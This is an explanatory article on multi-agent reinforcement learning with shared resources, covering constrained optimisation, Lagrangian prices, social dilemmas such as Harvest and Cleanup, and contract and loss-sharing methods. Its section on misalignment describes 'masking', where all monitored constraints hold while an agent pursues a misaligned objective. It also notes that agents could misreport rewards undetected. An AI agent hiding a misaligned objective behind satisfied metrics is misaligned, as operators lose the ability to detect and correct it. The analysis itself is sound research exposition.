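# Multi-agent reinforcement learning with shared resources, service-level constraints and misaligned agents

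## Learning agents, shared resources and service-level constraints

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once in a shared environment, each from the consequences of its own actions. Researchers apply it to radio networks, data centres, warehouses and power grids, where many controllers draw on one limited supply. For example, a mobile operator may run one program that requests spectrum for video customers and another that requests it from the same band for factory sensors. The operator has usually also promised each customer a minimum level of service. The operator can measure whether the programs deliver that service and stay within the band, but these measurements do not show whether each program's objective matches what the operator intended.

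### From one learner to several

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent (the program) receives an observation of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The environment then produces a new observation and a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to a larger return, the sum of rewards over time. Many formulations multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP).

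With several agents the corresponding model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name of stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, builds it from a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everybody's actions together. All agents act at the same moment. Compared with an MDP, two things have changed: the action is now a list with one entry per agent, and so is the reward. Agent i's expected return is

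J_i = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_i,t ]

where r_i,t is the reward of agent i at step t. J_i depends on the policies of all the agents, including those that agent i has no control over.

That dependence makes learning harder than it is for one agent. Suppose the sensor program in the mobile network learns that requesting spectrum at noon usually succeeds. The next week, the video program, which is also learning, starts requesting it at noon too. The physics of the radio channel and the rules for dividing the band haven't changed, but the sensor program's experience is now out of date. Murphy defines the probability of the next state from agent i's perspective as the true probability averaged over the other agents' actions under their policies, so it changes whenever those policies change. In practice, agents also often see only part of the state. The sensor program may observe the length of its own queue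 but nothing about the video queue.

### Team rewards, individual rewards and how to train

Designers can give all the agents the same reward or give each its own, and the choice matters a good deal when agents share resources. Agents with a common reward form a team, so any change that raises one agent's return raises it for all. If each agent has its own reward and there is no restriction on how the rewards relate, the agents are playing a general-sum game, and their interests may coincide in some states and conflict in others.

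The prisoner's dilemma, with Murphy's numbers, shows how the choice between individual and common rewards changes what agents do. Two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both accuse the other. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other serves five years. Accusing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so two agents that each minimize their own years both accuse and serve three years each. If both agents instead receive the same reward, the negative of their total years, silence becomes the better choice whatever the other does. It lowers the total from five to two when the other is silent and from six to five when the other accuses.

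If a hundred agents receive a common reward, an agent cannot easily separate the effect of its own action from the effects of the others' actions, which is the credit assignment problem. A common reward may also be unavailable, since customers who rent capacity from the same provider have no reason to train their software on each other's profits.

The reward also affects where training can take place. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) classifies methods by the information available during and after training. A single controller that observes everything and chooses every action is conceptually simplest, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each already have 5^10, or nearly ten million, joint actions. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone from its own observations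 and treats the others as part of the environment. This approach is easy to build and is the only option when there is no joint training phase.

Centralized training with decentralized execution lies between these. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, such as the other agents' actions or the full state. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. A common approach splits the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return. The critic can use all the information available in training because, as Murphy notes, the agents no longer use the critic at execution time. MAPPO, which recurs in experiments on shared resources, is a method of this kind.

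Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, call centralized training the dominant approach for cooperative agents. They add that it scales poorly with the number of agents, and that earlier work has questioned whether it beats independent learning in many settings. Centralized training also requires someone who can train all the agents together, which is often a lot to assume when the controllers come from different vendors or the software belongs to competing tenants.

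### Dividing a limited resource

An earlier line of work divided resources among agents that planned instead of learning. Each agent had a complete MDP model of its own task and could use it to compute its optimal policy. In *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, Dolgov and Durfee (2011) addressed a circular dependency between valuing resources and planning. A truck's value to a delivery agent is the extra revenue the agent can earn with it. To calculate that value, the agent has to plan which goods to carry, when to service the truck, and what to do after a breakdown, but it cannot plan until it knows whether it will have the truck. Dolgov and Durfee solved for the allocation and all the agents' policies in a single optimization problem that maximized the sum of the agents' utilities.

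For self-interested agents, Dolgov and Durfee turned the same method into an auction in which an agent submits its MDP as its bid, so it need not name a price for every possible bundle of resources. Their algorithm found optimal solutions within minutes to problems with a hundred distinct resources, for which a straightforward auction would have had agents listing up to 2^100 bundles. The method assumes that the auctioneer hands out the resources once, before any agent acts, and that the agents do not affect one another afterwards. Wu and Durfee (2014), in *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments*, relaxed the first restriction by letting agents exchange resources between phases of a mission. For example, a rover too small to carry both a camera and a gripper might swap one for the other at its base.

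Cameras and trucks are resources that an agent either holds or does not. The amount of spectrum, processor time or electricity in use, however, changes from moment to moment and results from the agents' policies. For these resources, it is more natural to limit total use and leave each agent free to act.

The constrained Markov decision process is the standard model of a limit on behaviour, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Each action produces a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a bound. Dolgov and Durfee give a telecommunications example in which the goal is to maximize throughput subject to a constraint on average delay. For one agent with a known model, linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

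In an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy picks one fixed action in each state, but with a constraint such a policy may not exist. Suppose a network link has a fast setting, which carries 10 units per step at a delay cost of 30, and a slow setting, which carries 4 units at a delay cost of 10. The average delay cost may not exceed 20. Always choosing the fast setting breaks the limit, while always choosing the slow one meets it but carries only 4 units per step. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss at each step carries 7 units on average, at an average delay cost of exactly 20.

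With several agents the cost can depend on what they all do together, and the constraint is then a shared one. In the notation of Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, the agents' policies are to make the expected returns J_i as large as possible subject to

C ≤ d

where C is the expected total of the shared cost and d is the budget. "As large as possible" needs a further decision, since the J_i can pull in different directions. An operator who controls all the agents can maximize welfare, W = Σ α_i J_i, with positive weights α_i that express how much each agent's return matters. If each agent instead maximizes its own return, the natural solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium, a joint choice from which no agent gains by changing its own part while the shared constraint still holds.

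In communications and cloud computing, the limits usually come from a service-level agreement (SLA), a promise of measurable service to a customer. Each target in the agreement, such as an average delay of at most 20 milliseconds or a data rate of at least 10 megabits per second, is a service-level objective (SLO). The delay target has the form C ≤ d. The data-rate target is a minimum, but it can be written in the same form by defining the cost as the shortfall below the promised rate.

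Whether a service meets its target can depend on how the operator computes the metric. The constraint uses an expected value, so it limits the average. If nine requests each take 10 milliseconds and a tenth takes 110, the average delay is 20 milliseconds. An SLO of 20 milliseconds on the average is then met, even though one request in ten takes more than five times that long. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues distinguish methods that enforce a limit at every step from methods that enforce it on the long-run average. A limit on the average suits resources for which a brief spike does no harm, but it is the wrong choice for collision avoidance.

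### Putting a price on the limit

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximize reward and have no built-in place for a constraint. The usual remedy is to convert the constraint into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agents train on a penalized reward,

r_i − λc

where c is the shared cost at the current step. From time to time the training program compares the measured total cost C with the budget and adjusts the price:

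λ ← max(0, λ + step × (C − d))

If the agents' cost C exceeds the budget d, the multiplier λ rises, which makes high-cost actions less attractive in the next round. If C is below d, λ falls, but the max keeps it from going negative, which would reward the agents for incurring cost. When λ settles, either the cost equals the budget and the constraint binds, or the agents stay under budget without a penalty, so λ is zero and the constraint is slack.

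In theory, converting the constraint into a penalty loses nothing, at least in some settings. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) invokes strong duality: under a stated assumption, choosing the policy to maximize the penalized return, and the penalty multiplier to minimize that maximum, solves the original constrained problem. The paper also handles minimum requirements directly. Each agent keeps its own multiplier and raises it after an episode in which its measured quantity fell below the threshold. However, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues cite a 2024 result that constrained cooperative learning is computationally intractable in general, so methods that work at scale assume extra structure.

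Practical implementations differ mostly in detail. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) starts from a version in which central critics estimate how much better than usual an action was for reward and how much worse than usual it was for the shared cost. Each actor then learns from the first of these advantages minus λ times the second.

The speeds of the two updates matter more, because a price that moves while the policies are still adapting to its last value is responding to outdated behaviour. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) therefore runs the policy learning on a fast timescale and the constraint on a slower one. It acknowledges that Lagrangian methods can be unstable or slow to converge, particularly where violations carry severe penalties.

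The network link above shows one way they go wrong. At price λ, the fast setting is worth 10 − 30λ and the slow one 4 − 10λ, so the two are equal at λ = 0.3. Below that price the agent always picks the fast setting, so the cost is 30 and the price rises. Above it the agent always picks the slow setting, so the cost is 10 and the price falls. The cost averages near 20 over a long run, but an engineer who stops training and deploys the current policy gets a link that either always exceeds the limit or always leaves half the allowance unused. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out more generally that standard Lagrangian methods can fail to produce a policy that satisfies the constraint. Their own method gives the agents the current price as an input, so the agents' behaviour can keep changing with it after training.

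### Three tenants and 60 units

A small example without learning shows how the price works. Three tenants share 60 units of server capacity. Tenant A values x units at 30 ln x, tenant B at 20 ln x and tenant C at 10 ln x. The logarithm makes each further unit worth less than the one before it, and the weights make the same allocation worth three times as much to A as to C.

Facing a price λ, a tenant with weight w maximizes w ln x − λx. The derivative, w/x − λ, is zero at x = w/λ, so each tenant demands its weight divided by the price. (The shared cost in the penalized reward is the total use and not just the tenant's own. This makes no difference here, since a tenant can change only its own part of the total.) Total demand is 60/λ. Starting from λ = 0.5 with a step of 0.005, the update runs as follows:

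| Updates so far | Price λ | A | B | C | Total demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 34.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 0.918 | 32.7 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 65.4 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 31.2 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 62.4 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 |
| limit | 1.000 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 |

The first update adds 0.005 × (120 − 60) = 0.3 to the price. Near the end, each update removes about 30% of the remaining gap. Demand stays above capacity as it falls, so a system that must respect the limit throughout training needs a higher starting price or some other safeguard.

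The step size must also be chosen carefully. With a step of 0.05, the first update overshoots to a price of 3.5, at which the tenants take only 17 units between them. The price then drops to 1.36 and then 0.57, jumps to 2.85, and never settles.

If no tenant could use more than 15 units, the resource would have slack. Total demand at the starting price would be 45, so the price would fall by 0.075 at each update and reach zero at the seventh.

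At a price of 1, the last unit is worth the same to every tenant (30/30, 20/20 and 10/10), so moving capacity from one tenant to another cannot raise total welfare. Welfare, the sum of the three tenants' values, is 185.0. An equal split of 20 units each gives 179.7, and reversing the priced division, with 10 units for A and 30 for C, gives 163.0. All three divisions use exactly 60 units, so the capacity meter shows the same reading for each.

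The tenants did not need to know each other's weights to find the best division, and the program that set the price received only total demand. This is why the method scales to many agents. But the division is only as good as the weights the tenants act on, and once the price had adjusted, total demand would be the same even if one tenant's software acted on an inflated weight.

### What counts as misaligned

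A misaligned objective is one that conflicts with the operator's purpose for the whole system, whether the designers built it in through the training reward or the agent acquired it in some other way. Applying this definition requires stating the purpose separately from the constraints. For the three tenants, the purpose is to maximize total value, computed with the true weights, and the 60 units are only a constraint on how to do so. Several other problems look similar from the outside, but each needs a different fix.

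A constraint violation is defined by a measured quantity, so agents with good objectives can cause one, as the honest tenants did when they demanded 120 units at a price that was too low. Experiments with trained agents also measure goal achievement separately from constraint satisfaction. *SafeDiSTL* reports results on a simulated transport task in which agents must reach a goal and respect a shared constraint. With one obstacle, agents trained by MAPPO reached the goal in 75.7% of episodes, satisfied the constraint in 10.4%, and did both in 8.8%. Violations on that scale are serious but hard to overlook, because the experimenters measure whether the constraint is satisfied.

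Agents can learn poorly even when they all share the operator's objective exactly. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which two agents receive the same reward and each picks one of three actions, 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 10 if both pick 0, 6 if both pick 1, and 4 if both pick 2. If one picks 0 and the other picks 1, they lose 20, and every other mismatch gives a reward of zero. Early in training the partner still acts at random, so an agent that tries action 0 averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3. Action 1 averages about −4.7 and action 2 about 1.3, so both agents settle on action 2 and receive 4 instead of the 10 available. Garrido-Merchán lists remedies that change only the learning rule, such as making agents raise their estimates faster than they lower them. Such remedies would not help with a misaligned agent, because better learning would make it more effective at pursuing an objective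 the operator does not want.

An unequal division may be what the operator intended. Tenant C gets a third of what A gets, and C's customers may well think this unfair, perhaps rightly. But the agents have carried out the operator's purpose, so the complaint belongs with whoever chose it. An operator who cared about equal shares would have to write that into the welfare function, and could then use that function to fault the 30/20/10 division.

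Self-interest is the hardest case to classify. An individual reward is misaligned when pursuing it, under the prices and rules in force, works against the purpose, so a reward that is harmless under one set of rules can become misaligned under another. The three tenants are entirely selfish, and at the right price their choices produce the best total. The two prisoners are also selfish, but if the purpose is to minimize total years in prison, their choices triple that total from two to six.

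Masking occurs when every monitored constraint holds although at least one agent has a misaligned objective. This is possible because the price update responds to C − d, so any mixture of objectives that brings the total C back to the budget d satisfies the constraint. How often masking arises among trained agents, and whether the service-level measurements that operators already collect would expose it, are separate questions that depend on the particular system.

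## Self-interested learners harvesting a common resource, and contracts between them

Harvest is a computer game in which several learning agents share a resource that they can exhaust. The agents move around a grid where some tiles hold apples, and an agent collects an apple by stepping onto its tile, which earns a reward of 1. An empty tile grows a new apple sooner when more apples remain nearby, and a patch with no apples left never regrows.

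Suppose a patch has ten tiles, and each empty tile's chance of growing an apple at each step is 1% for every apple still in the patch. The patch grows apples fastest when five are left, at (5 × 5)/100 = 0.25 apples per step. Agents that kept it at five and picked only the regrowth would collect about 250 apples in 1,000 steps, compared with ten if they picked the patch clean at the start.

When five agents share the patch, each gets about 50 apples if they harvest with restraint and about two if they strip it. Each agent still has an incentive to pick one more apple, because it keeps the whole apple, while most of the lost regrowth would have gone to the other four. The others can also take any apple it leaves.

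If the operator wants to maximize the total harvest over the whole episode, rewarding each agent only for the apples it collects is misaligned under these rules. The standard game has no limit of the form C ≤ d on the agents, although researchers have also run Harvest with a shared cost budget.

In the companion game, Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and apples grow in the orchard only while the waste is low enough. Agents earn nothing for removing waste, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out that they cannot pick apples while cleaning. In the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes, each use of the cleaning beam also reduces the agent's reward by 1. Each agent does best if another one cleans, but if they all wait for that, no apples grow. Cleanup therefore tests whether any agent will do unrewarded work, rather than whether agents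 can hold back from harvesting, as Harvest does.

### What selfish learners do

Leibo and colleagues introduced the term sequential social dilemma for games of this kind in 2017. In these games, cooperation is a policy that agents have to learn and follow over many steps, rather than a single choice as in the prisoner's dilemma. Their game Gathering poses a different dilemma from Harvest. In the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes, apples return on a fixed 25-step timer, so picking does not slow their regrowth. But an agent can fire a beam at a rival, and two hits remove the rival for 25 steps. Agents can share the apples peacefully, or they can spend time shooting rivals to have the apples to themselves, which lowers the total collected.

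Harvest usually includes such a beam too. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that agents in earlier experiments with the game learned in three stages. They first explore. Then they become good at picking apples and strip the orchard, and collective returns collapse. Finally, they learn to use the beam strategically, so fewer agents remain active, and those harvest the apples that grow back. The orchard recovers because the agents exclude one another, not because any of them has learned restraint. An operator who tracked only the number of apples would see the recovery but not its cause.

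Without effective exclusion, selfish learners tend to remain at the second stage. In the Harvest runs of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), the baseline agents' collective reward rose steeply early in training and then peaked. After training, they earned reward more slowly as each game went on, and hardly any apples were left on the map at the end. Yet these agents divided what they picked quite evenly, as did agents trained by every other method in the comparison.

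*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this evenness as one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal shares. Five selfish learners scored 0.973 in Harvest and 0.841 in Cleanup, where agents earn nothing while cleaning. Selfish agents in Harvest can therefore meet a demanding target for equal shares while using up the orchard.

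Selfish learners still fail at these games in the most recent work. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes independent deep learners as failing to cooperate in Harvest, Cleanup and Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) finds that language models also free-ride in a variant of Cleanup and exhaust a variant of Harvest.

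Whether the dilemma arises depends on crowding. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, trained two, four and eight agents in Harvest. With two agents, selfish training produced the highest welfare of all the methods they tried, because the grid was wide enough for the agents to keep out of each other's way.

### Two measures of the conflict

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses through self-interest. It is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium (a joint choice from which no agent gains by deviating alone) divided by the lowest total cost that any joint choice achieves. A value of 1 means that the group loses nothing through self-interest. The two prisoners serve six years in total at their equilibrium and could have served two, so their price of anarchy is 3.

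*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the measure with four drivers travelling from S to E. One route runs through A and the other through B. The roads S–A and B–E each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on that road, while A–E and S–B always take 45 minutes each. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a road from A to B that takes no time to drive. A driver on the A route who switches to S–A–B–E shares the first road with one other driver and the last road with two, and needs 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. The other drivers also save time by switching, so all four end up using the shortcut and need 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to a 45-minute road would need 85, so nobody does. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

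This ratio is hard to compute for a game like Harvest because it requires both the best joint policy and the worst equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues call the computation intractable in general. In their experiments with larger games, they compare the agents with a team trained to maximize the total return.

The selfishness level measures how much weight agents would have to put on everyone's welfare before cooperation became stable. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, apply this measure, which Apt and Schäfer introduced, to social dilemmas. Each agent's payoff p_i becomes

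p_i + α × (sum of all payoffs)

and the selfishness level is the smallest α ≥ 0 at which some best outcome for the group is also a Nash equilibrium.

For the prisoners, with payoffs counted as negative years, staying silent beside a silent partner is worth −1 − 2α, and accusing that partner is worth 0 − 5α. The two are equal at α = 1/3. In general, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and S the payoff of that cooperator. When defecting is tempting (T > R), the level is

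(T − R) / (2R − T − S)

Roesch and colleagues print the formula without S, which gives the same result when S is zero.

At a selfishness level of 1/3, mutual silence is stable, but so is mutual accusation, so agents with this much concern for others may still fail to cooperate. If the partner accuses, a prisoner's penalty is 3 + 6/3 = 5 for accusing in return and 5 + 5/3, or about 6.7, for staying silent. Mutual accusation stops being an equilibrium only when α exceeds 2. Roesch and colleagues derive the general condition for this and identify the game with both equilibria as a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate.

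They extend the measure to two-player sequential dilemmas by computing it at each state where the players face a dilemma and taking the largest value. This was too complex to compute for Harvest and Cleanup, so they set α by hand in those experiments. An α of 100 noticeably raised welfare in both games. At that weight, an agent's private reward is about a hundredth of what it maximizes, so the result mostly confirms that agents cooperate when trained as a team.

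### Contracts between selfish agents

Formal contracts let agents transfer reward to one another while remaining selfish. Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects must give the other 1.5 units of reward. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
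| One cooperates, one defects | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

With the contract in force, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. It yields −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator, and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Selfish players also have reason to sign the contract, since they expect −1 each with it and −2 each without it.

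In a Markov game, a contract θ assigns a transfer to every agent for each combination of state and joint action, and the transfers always sum to zero. It can also include a one-off transfer on signing. Before play begins, one designated agent proposes a contract from a given set, and then all the agents accept or refuse it. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts, in which case agent i's reward at each step changes from R_i(s, a) to R_i(s, a) + θ_i(s, a). The agents may still take any action.

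In Cleanup, for example, an agent can offer the others a payment for each piece of waste they remove. The offer is worth making if the extra apples are worth more than the payments. Gifting, a simpler scheme in which agents can give reward away whenever they like, fails here because it does not change which joint policies are Nash equilibria. Contracts that bind agents to particular actions without payment would also fail, because no selfish agent would agree to clean for nothing.

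Unlike with the price λ on a shared constraint, the agents choose a contract's price themselves, and the payment goes to the other agents.

The main theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, including states that play never reaches. This requirement rules out empty threats, such as an agent's threat never to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if every agent observes the full state and the available contracts include transfers as large as R_max/(1 − γ), every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximizes total welfare. Here R_max is the largest reward possible in one step, so R_max/(1 − γ) is the most an agent could ever collect.

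The payoffs in the table illustrate the proof. Without a contract, the responding player gets −2, so it will refuse any contract that leaves it with less. The two players' combined payoff is at most −2, so the proposer can get at most −2 − (−2) = 0.

One contract reaches this bound by fining any departure from the welfare-maximizing policies so heavily that nobody departs, and by charging the responder 1 for signing. The proposer ends with −1 + 1 = 0 and the responder with −1 − 1 = −2. A contract with a lower total could not give the proposer 0 without pushing the responder below −2, so a selfish proposer chooses the efficient contract.

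The responder is then indifferent between accepting and refusing, so it might refuse. The appendix to the 2022 preprint *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* shows that no equilibrium contains such a refusal. If the responder refused, the proposer could win acceptance by lowering the fee by any amount, however small, so it would have no best offer.

By the same argument, the proposer keeps the whole gain. Total welfare is at its maximum, but the other agents are no better off than without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this harmless for a fleet of robots with one owner but unfair otherwise. A designer can limit the transfers to spread the gain, though this may reduce total welfare.

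The theorem also requires that only one agent ever makes proposals. If several can, an agent may steer the early game towards states in which it would lose little by refusing another agent's later offer. This gives it more bargaining power, but the group's total can then fall short of the best possible.

### Training agents to use contracts

An equilibrium result does not guarantee that learning agents will reach the equilibrium. To judge a proposed contract, an agent has to know how everyone would behave under it, but early in training no agent behaves sensibly under any contract. A good contract may look bad only because the agents have not yet learned to respond to it, and the proposer may then stop offering it.

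Christoffersen and colleagues address this with a training procedure called MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning). For the first nine-tenths of the training episodes, the program enforces randomly drawn contracts, and the agents learn to play under each. It then freezes their play, and in the remaining tenth the agents learn only which contracts to propose and accept, using reliable experience of what each contract is worth.

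Each contract in the experiments has one adjustable number. In Harvest, an agent that takes an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of five pays a fine of between 0 and 10 units, divided equally among the other agents. An apple is worth 1, so any fine above 1 makes taking such an apple a net loss. In Cleanup, the other agents pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, so at the top rate, removing five pieces earns as much as one apple.

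The experiments compared MOCA with selfish training, gifting, contracts trained in the ordinary way, and joint training, in which a single learner controls all the agents and maximizes their total reward. Over five runs per setting, MOCA matched or exceeded the welfare of joint training in Cleanup, in a traffic game where cars must let an ambulance merge, and in Harvest, except in its mild two-agent version. In several cases it did far better. Contracts trained in the ordinary way coped with the prisoner's dilemma but fell behind MOCA in Cleanup with four and eight agents. They did better than MOCA in a simple public-goods game.

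Contracts could beat joint training because the joint learner's score is not the best achievable total. The joint learner has to search a very large action space and may have learned badly. More important, the designers built much of the solution into the contracts. They already knew that apples in thin patches need protecting, and left the agents to agree on the price. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the contracts by hand and that it may be harder in other domains to tell what a contract should reward. They also removed the beam from Harvest, so the experiments do not show whether agents would still spare thin patches if they could shoot their rivals.

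### Sharing losses and adjusting gradients

D3C, the method of Gemp and colleagues, changes each agent's objective without negotiation. Each agent divides responsibility for its loss (negative reward) among the group, itself included, in fractions that sum to 1. Agent 1 might keep 90% of its loss and pass on 10%. If it also takes on 30% of agent 2's loss and 50% of agent 3's, it minimizes 0.9 f_1 + 0.3 f_2 + 0.5 f_3, where f_i is the original loss of agent i. This leaves the group's total loss unchanged, a property called budget balance.

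A two-player game shows how mixing losses changes behaviour. Player 1 picks a number x_1 between 0 and 1 and has the loss x_1² + (x_2 − 1)². Player 2 picks x_2 from the same range and has the loss x_2² + (x_1 − 1)². Picking a higher number raises a player's own loss and lowers the other's, so selfish players both pick 0 and lose 1 each. If both picked 1/2, they would lose only 1/2 each. A player that minimizes a times its own loss plus b times the other's picks b/(a + b). This is 0.01 with D3C's starting values for two agents, a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, and rises to the efficient 1/2 when a and b are equal.

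D3C finds the fractions using an upper bound on a local version of the price of anarchy, which each agent can estimate from its own learning. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its fractions while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a small random change to its fractions for a while and moves them in the opposite direction if it has done worse.

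D3C brought the four drivers close to the 65-minute solution, while ordinary gradient descent led them to 80 minutes. In Cleanup with five agents, it raised both total welfare and individual rewards above those of selfish learners. Training the agents directly on total welfare always produced a fixed division of labour, with three agents eating and two cleaning for no reward. D3C agents took turns, and all ended with a positive return. An operator interested only in total welfare might prefer the fixed division, but it would be hard to persuade the two customers whose agents do the cleaning to accept it.

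Budget balance limits the outcomes D3C can reach. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues found that, in the two-player game above, fixed total responsibility allows both players to contribute less than 1/2 or both to contribute more, but not one to contribute more and the other less. When one player takes on a larger share of the other's loss, the other keeps a smaller share of its own, which pushes both contributions in the same direction. If agents may discard part of their losses, they can reach any pair of contributions.

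Kwon and colleagues also show that mixing has no effect when all the agents share one objective, since any weighted average of identical losses is the same loss. Mixing therefore cannot correct a wrong objective that all the agents share.

AgA (altruistic gradient adjustment), the method of Li and colleagues, intervenes at the learning update. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) contrasts it with methods that reshape rewards. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a policy's parameters raises the loss fastest, and ordinary learning steps the opposite way. AgA replaces the gradient with

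g_c + λ (g + H g_c)

where g_c is the gradient of a collective loss, g collects the gradients of the agents' individual losses, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. Here λ is a fixed weight and not the price of a constraint. The term H g_c points towards or away from places where the collective gradient vanishes. Li and colleagues prove that the right choice of sign for λ pulls learning towards stable solutions of the collective problem and pushes it away from unstable ones.

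In a two-player public-goods game with a maximum total of 3, AgA averaged 2.90 over 50 runs. Learners that followed only the collective gradient averaged 2.81, and selfish learners averaged 2.32. In Cleanup, AgA reached a welfare of 105.15, about 56% more than the next-best method, which was based on the selfishness level. In Harvest, AgA beat the next-best method by 33.55.

These margins probably overstate AgA's advantage. Li and colleagues tried four values of λ on Cleanup and Harvest, picked the best, and compared AgA with the other methods on the same two games. AgA's collective loss in these games also includes a term for equal shares, so some of the gain may come from the objective rather than the adjusted gradient.

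The three methods require different degrees of control over the agents. AgA needs a trainer with access to every agent's loss and parameters, so it suits someone who owns all the agents. D3C lets the agents learn separately, but each must broadcast its reward. An agent can refuse a contract, although MOCA still trains all the agents on a common schedule.

### Observation, enforcement and consent

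A contract can penalize only what someone can observe. In general, the theorem requires the contract to depend on the state and on every agent's actions. Christoffersen and colleagues relax this requirement for cases where every deviation by every agent leads to a recognizably different next state. The contract can then depend on states alone, because they show which agent deviated. The theorem no longer applies when agents see only part of the state.

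Rewards are harder to observe than actions. D3C agents broadcast their rewards, but a company that rents server capacity would hardly want competitors to know how much it gains from each unit. The company might also have reason to lie, and D3C does not check what agents broadcast.

Mohamed and colleagues give agents social preferences that don't require seeing other agents' rewards. During training, each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies the same predictor to the others' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The agent's objective includes an extra term based on these estimates, such as inequity aversion, which penalizes the agent for receiving less or more reward than the others.

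Two details were needed to make this work. An agent that only cleans the river stops seeing apple rewards and could forget how to predict them, so the training program keeps replaying its rewarded experiences. An agent that has just cleaned also looks badly off if judged only by past rewards, although apples will soon grow for it, so one variant adds an estimate of future reward.

In Cleanup and Escape Room, the best of these agents matched agents that could read the others' true rewards. With inequity aversion in Cleanup, they produced more, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that could read the true rewards still had the highest total, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent.

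The method still gives every agent the observations and actions of all the others during training, and its estimates are accurate only if the agents have the same reward function. If another agent values something different, the estimate describes what the observer would want in that agent's place. An agent with a misaligned objective would then look like an ordinary one that was doing well or badly.

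These simulations enforce contracts automatically. The program adds the transfer to the agent's reward, so, as Christoffersen and colleagues note, agents cannot break a contract. Outside a simulation, somebody has to measure the apples, calculate the payment and make sure it counts towards the quantity the agent actually maximizes. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests contracts between language-model agents, objects that players often cannot transfer utility to one another.

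Enforcement also depends on the agents having the objectives that the contract assumes. A fine of 2 for taking an apple from a thin patch deters an agent that values an apple at 1. If one agent's software values an apple at 3, that agent keeps picking and pays the fine. The other agents still receive the fine, so the contract's terms are all met, but the patch disappears.

Any agent can refuse a contract, but refusing means going back to the dilemma, and an agent that expects almost nothing there will accept almost any terms. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) also makes cooperation voluntary, by letting agents choose whether to join a federation. The federation maintains one common policy aimed at the average reward and another aimed at equal rewards. Each member trains on its own reward, with a penalty for moving its policy's parameters too far from those of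 the common policies, and uploads the result. The federation uses these uploads to update the common policies. A variant replaces the central federation with local groups whose members exchange parameters or gradients directly.

Both versions achieved higher collective returns than the baselines shown with them in Cleanup and Harvest, with three and with five agents. Dong and colleagues used three other resource games, including one about scheduling jobs, to test whether agents benefit from staying out of the federation. Agents outside it earned less than members in all three.

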